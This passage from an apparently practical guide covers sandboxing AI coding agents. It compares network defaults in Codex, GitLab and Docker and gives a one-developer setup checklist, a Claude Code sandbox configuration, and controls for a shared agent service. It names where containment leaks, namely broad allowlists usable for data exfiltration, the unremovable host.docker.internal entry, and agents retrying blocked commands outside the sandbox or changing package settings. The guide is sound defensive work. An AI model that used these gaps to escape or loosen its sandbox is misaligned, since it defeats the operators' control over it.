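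The first three entries in the Codex row come from OpenAI's documentation for the cloud version, and the last comes from the code of the local version, so the row doesn't show how the cloud version fails.

None of these defaults includes a registry proxy with package rules, so if a product allows access to PyPI, the agent can install a version published a minute ago. An operator who wants Acme's rules has to add a proxy and configure the product to use it.

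The optional lists are broad. GitLab's recommended list has more than 100 domains, including GitHub and Amazon's public file storage. GitLab warns that someone could use these domains to take data out. An operator who needs only Python packages should allow the package registry by name and leave the list turned off.

Even GitLab's shortest list always permits `host.docker.internal`, a name that containers use for the machine they run on, and nobody can remove that entry. The agent can therefore reach any service on the build machine that accepts such connections, so the machine should run as few such services as possible.

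Docker makes the user choose a policy before the first sandbox runs, so there is no default to overlook. The Locked Down policy blocks even the model's API until the user permits it. Locked Down is a good starting point for an agent like Acme's, because the finished allowlist then contains only what somebody chose.

### A minimum set-up for one developer

A developer working alone can have a useful boundary in an afternoon, without a registry proxy:

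1. Put the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that its hooks and MCP servers are inside too.
2. Deny all network access except to the model's API, the code host and the registry.
3. Make the software refuse to run without its sandbox.
4. Give the agent a token for one repository and keep all other keys out of its reach.
5. Set pip's minimum release age to seven days. The agent could change this setting, but it still protects against a bad release that nobody has noticed yet.
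6. Run one probe of each kind after every update to the sandbox software.

Someone who stays at the keyboard can make do with Claude Code's built-in shell sandbox and settings like these:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["github.com", "pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"]
    },
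    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] }
  }
}
```

The third setting stops Claude Code from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The last line stops commands from reading login keys, which the sandbox otherwise allows. The list omits the model's API because Claude Code contacts it from outside this sandbox.

### What a shared service adds

A service that runs agents for a whole company has more to lose and fewer people watching each run. It needs package rules that no agent can change, enforced by a registry proxy whose own egress is restricted. Each sandbox needs its own identity and credentials, and the service needs probes before every run. Policy changes need review and an end date, and both proxies need spare capacity. The service also needs automatic stops and a person on call with the authority to keep a sandbox stopped.

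Few companies will build all of this at once. Restricting the registry proxy's egress should come first, because it takes only a few lines and limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Failing closed and the start-up probes come next, because every other control depends on the boundary being in place. Signed records can wait until somebody outside the company asks for proof.
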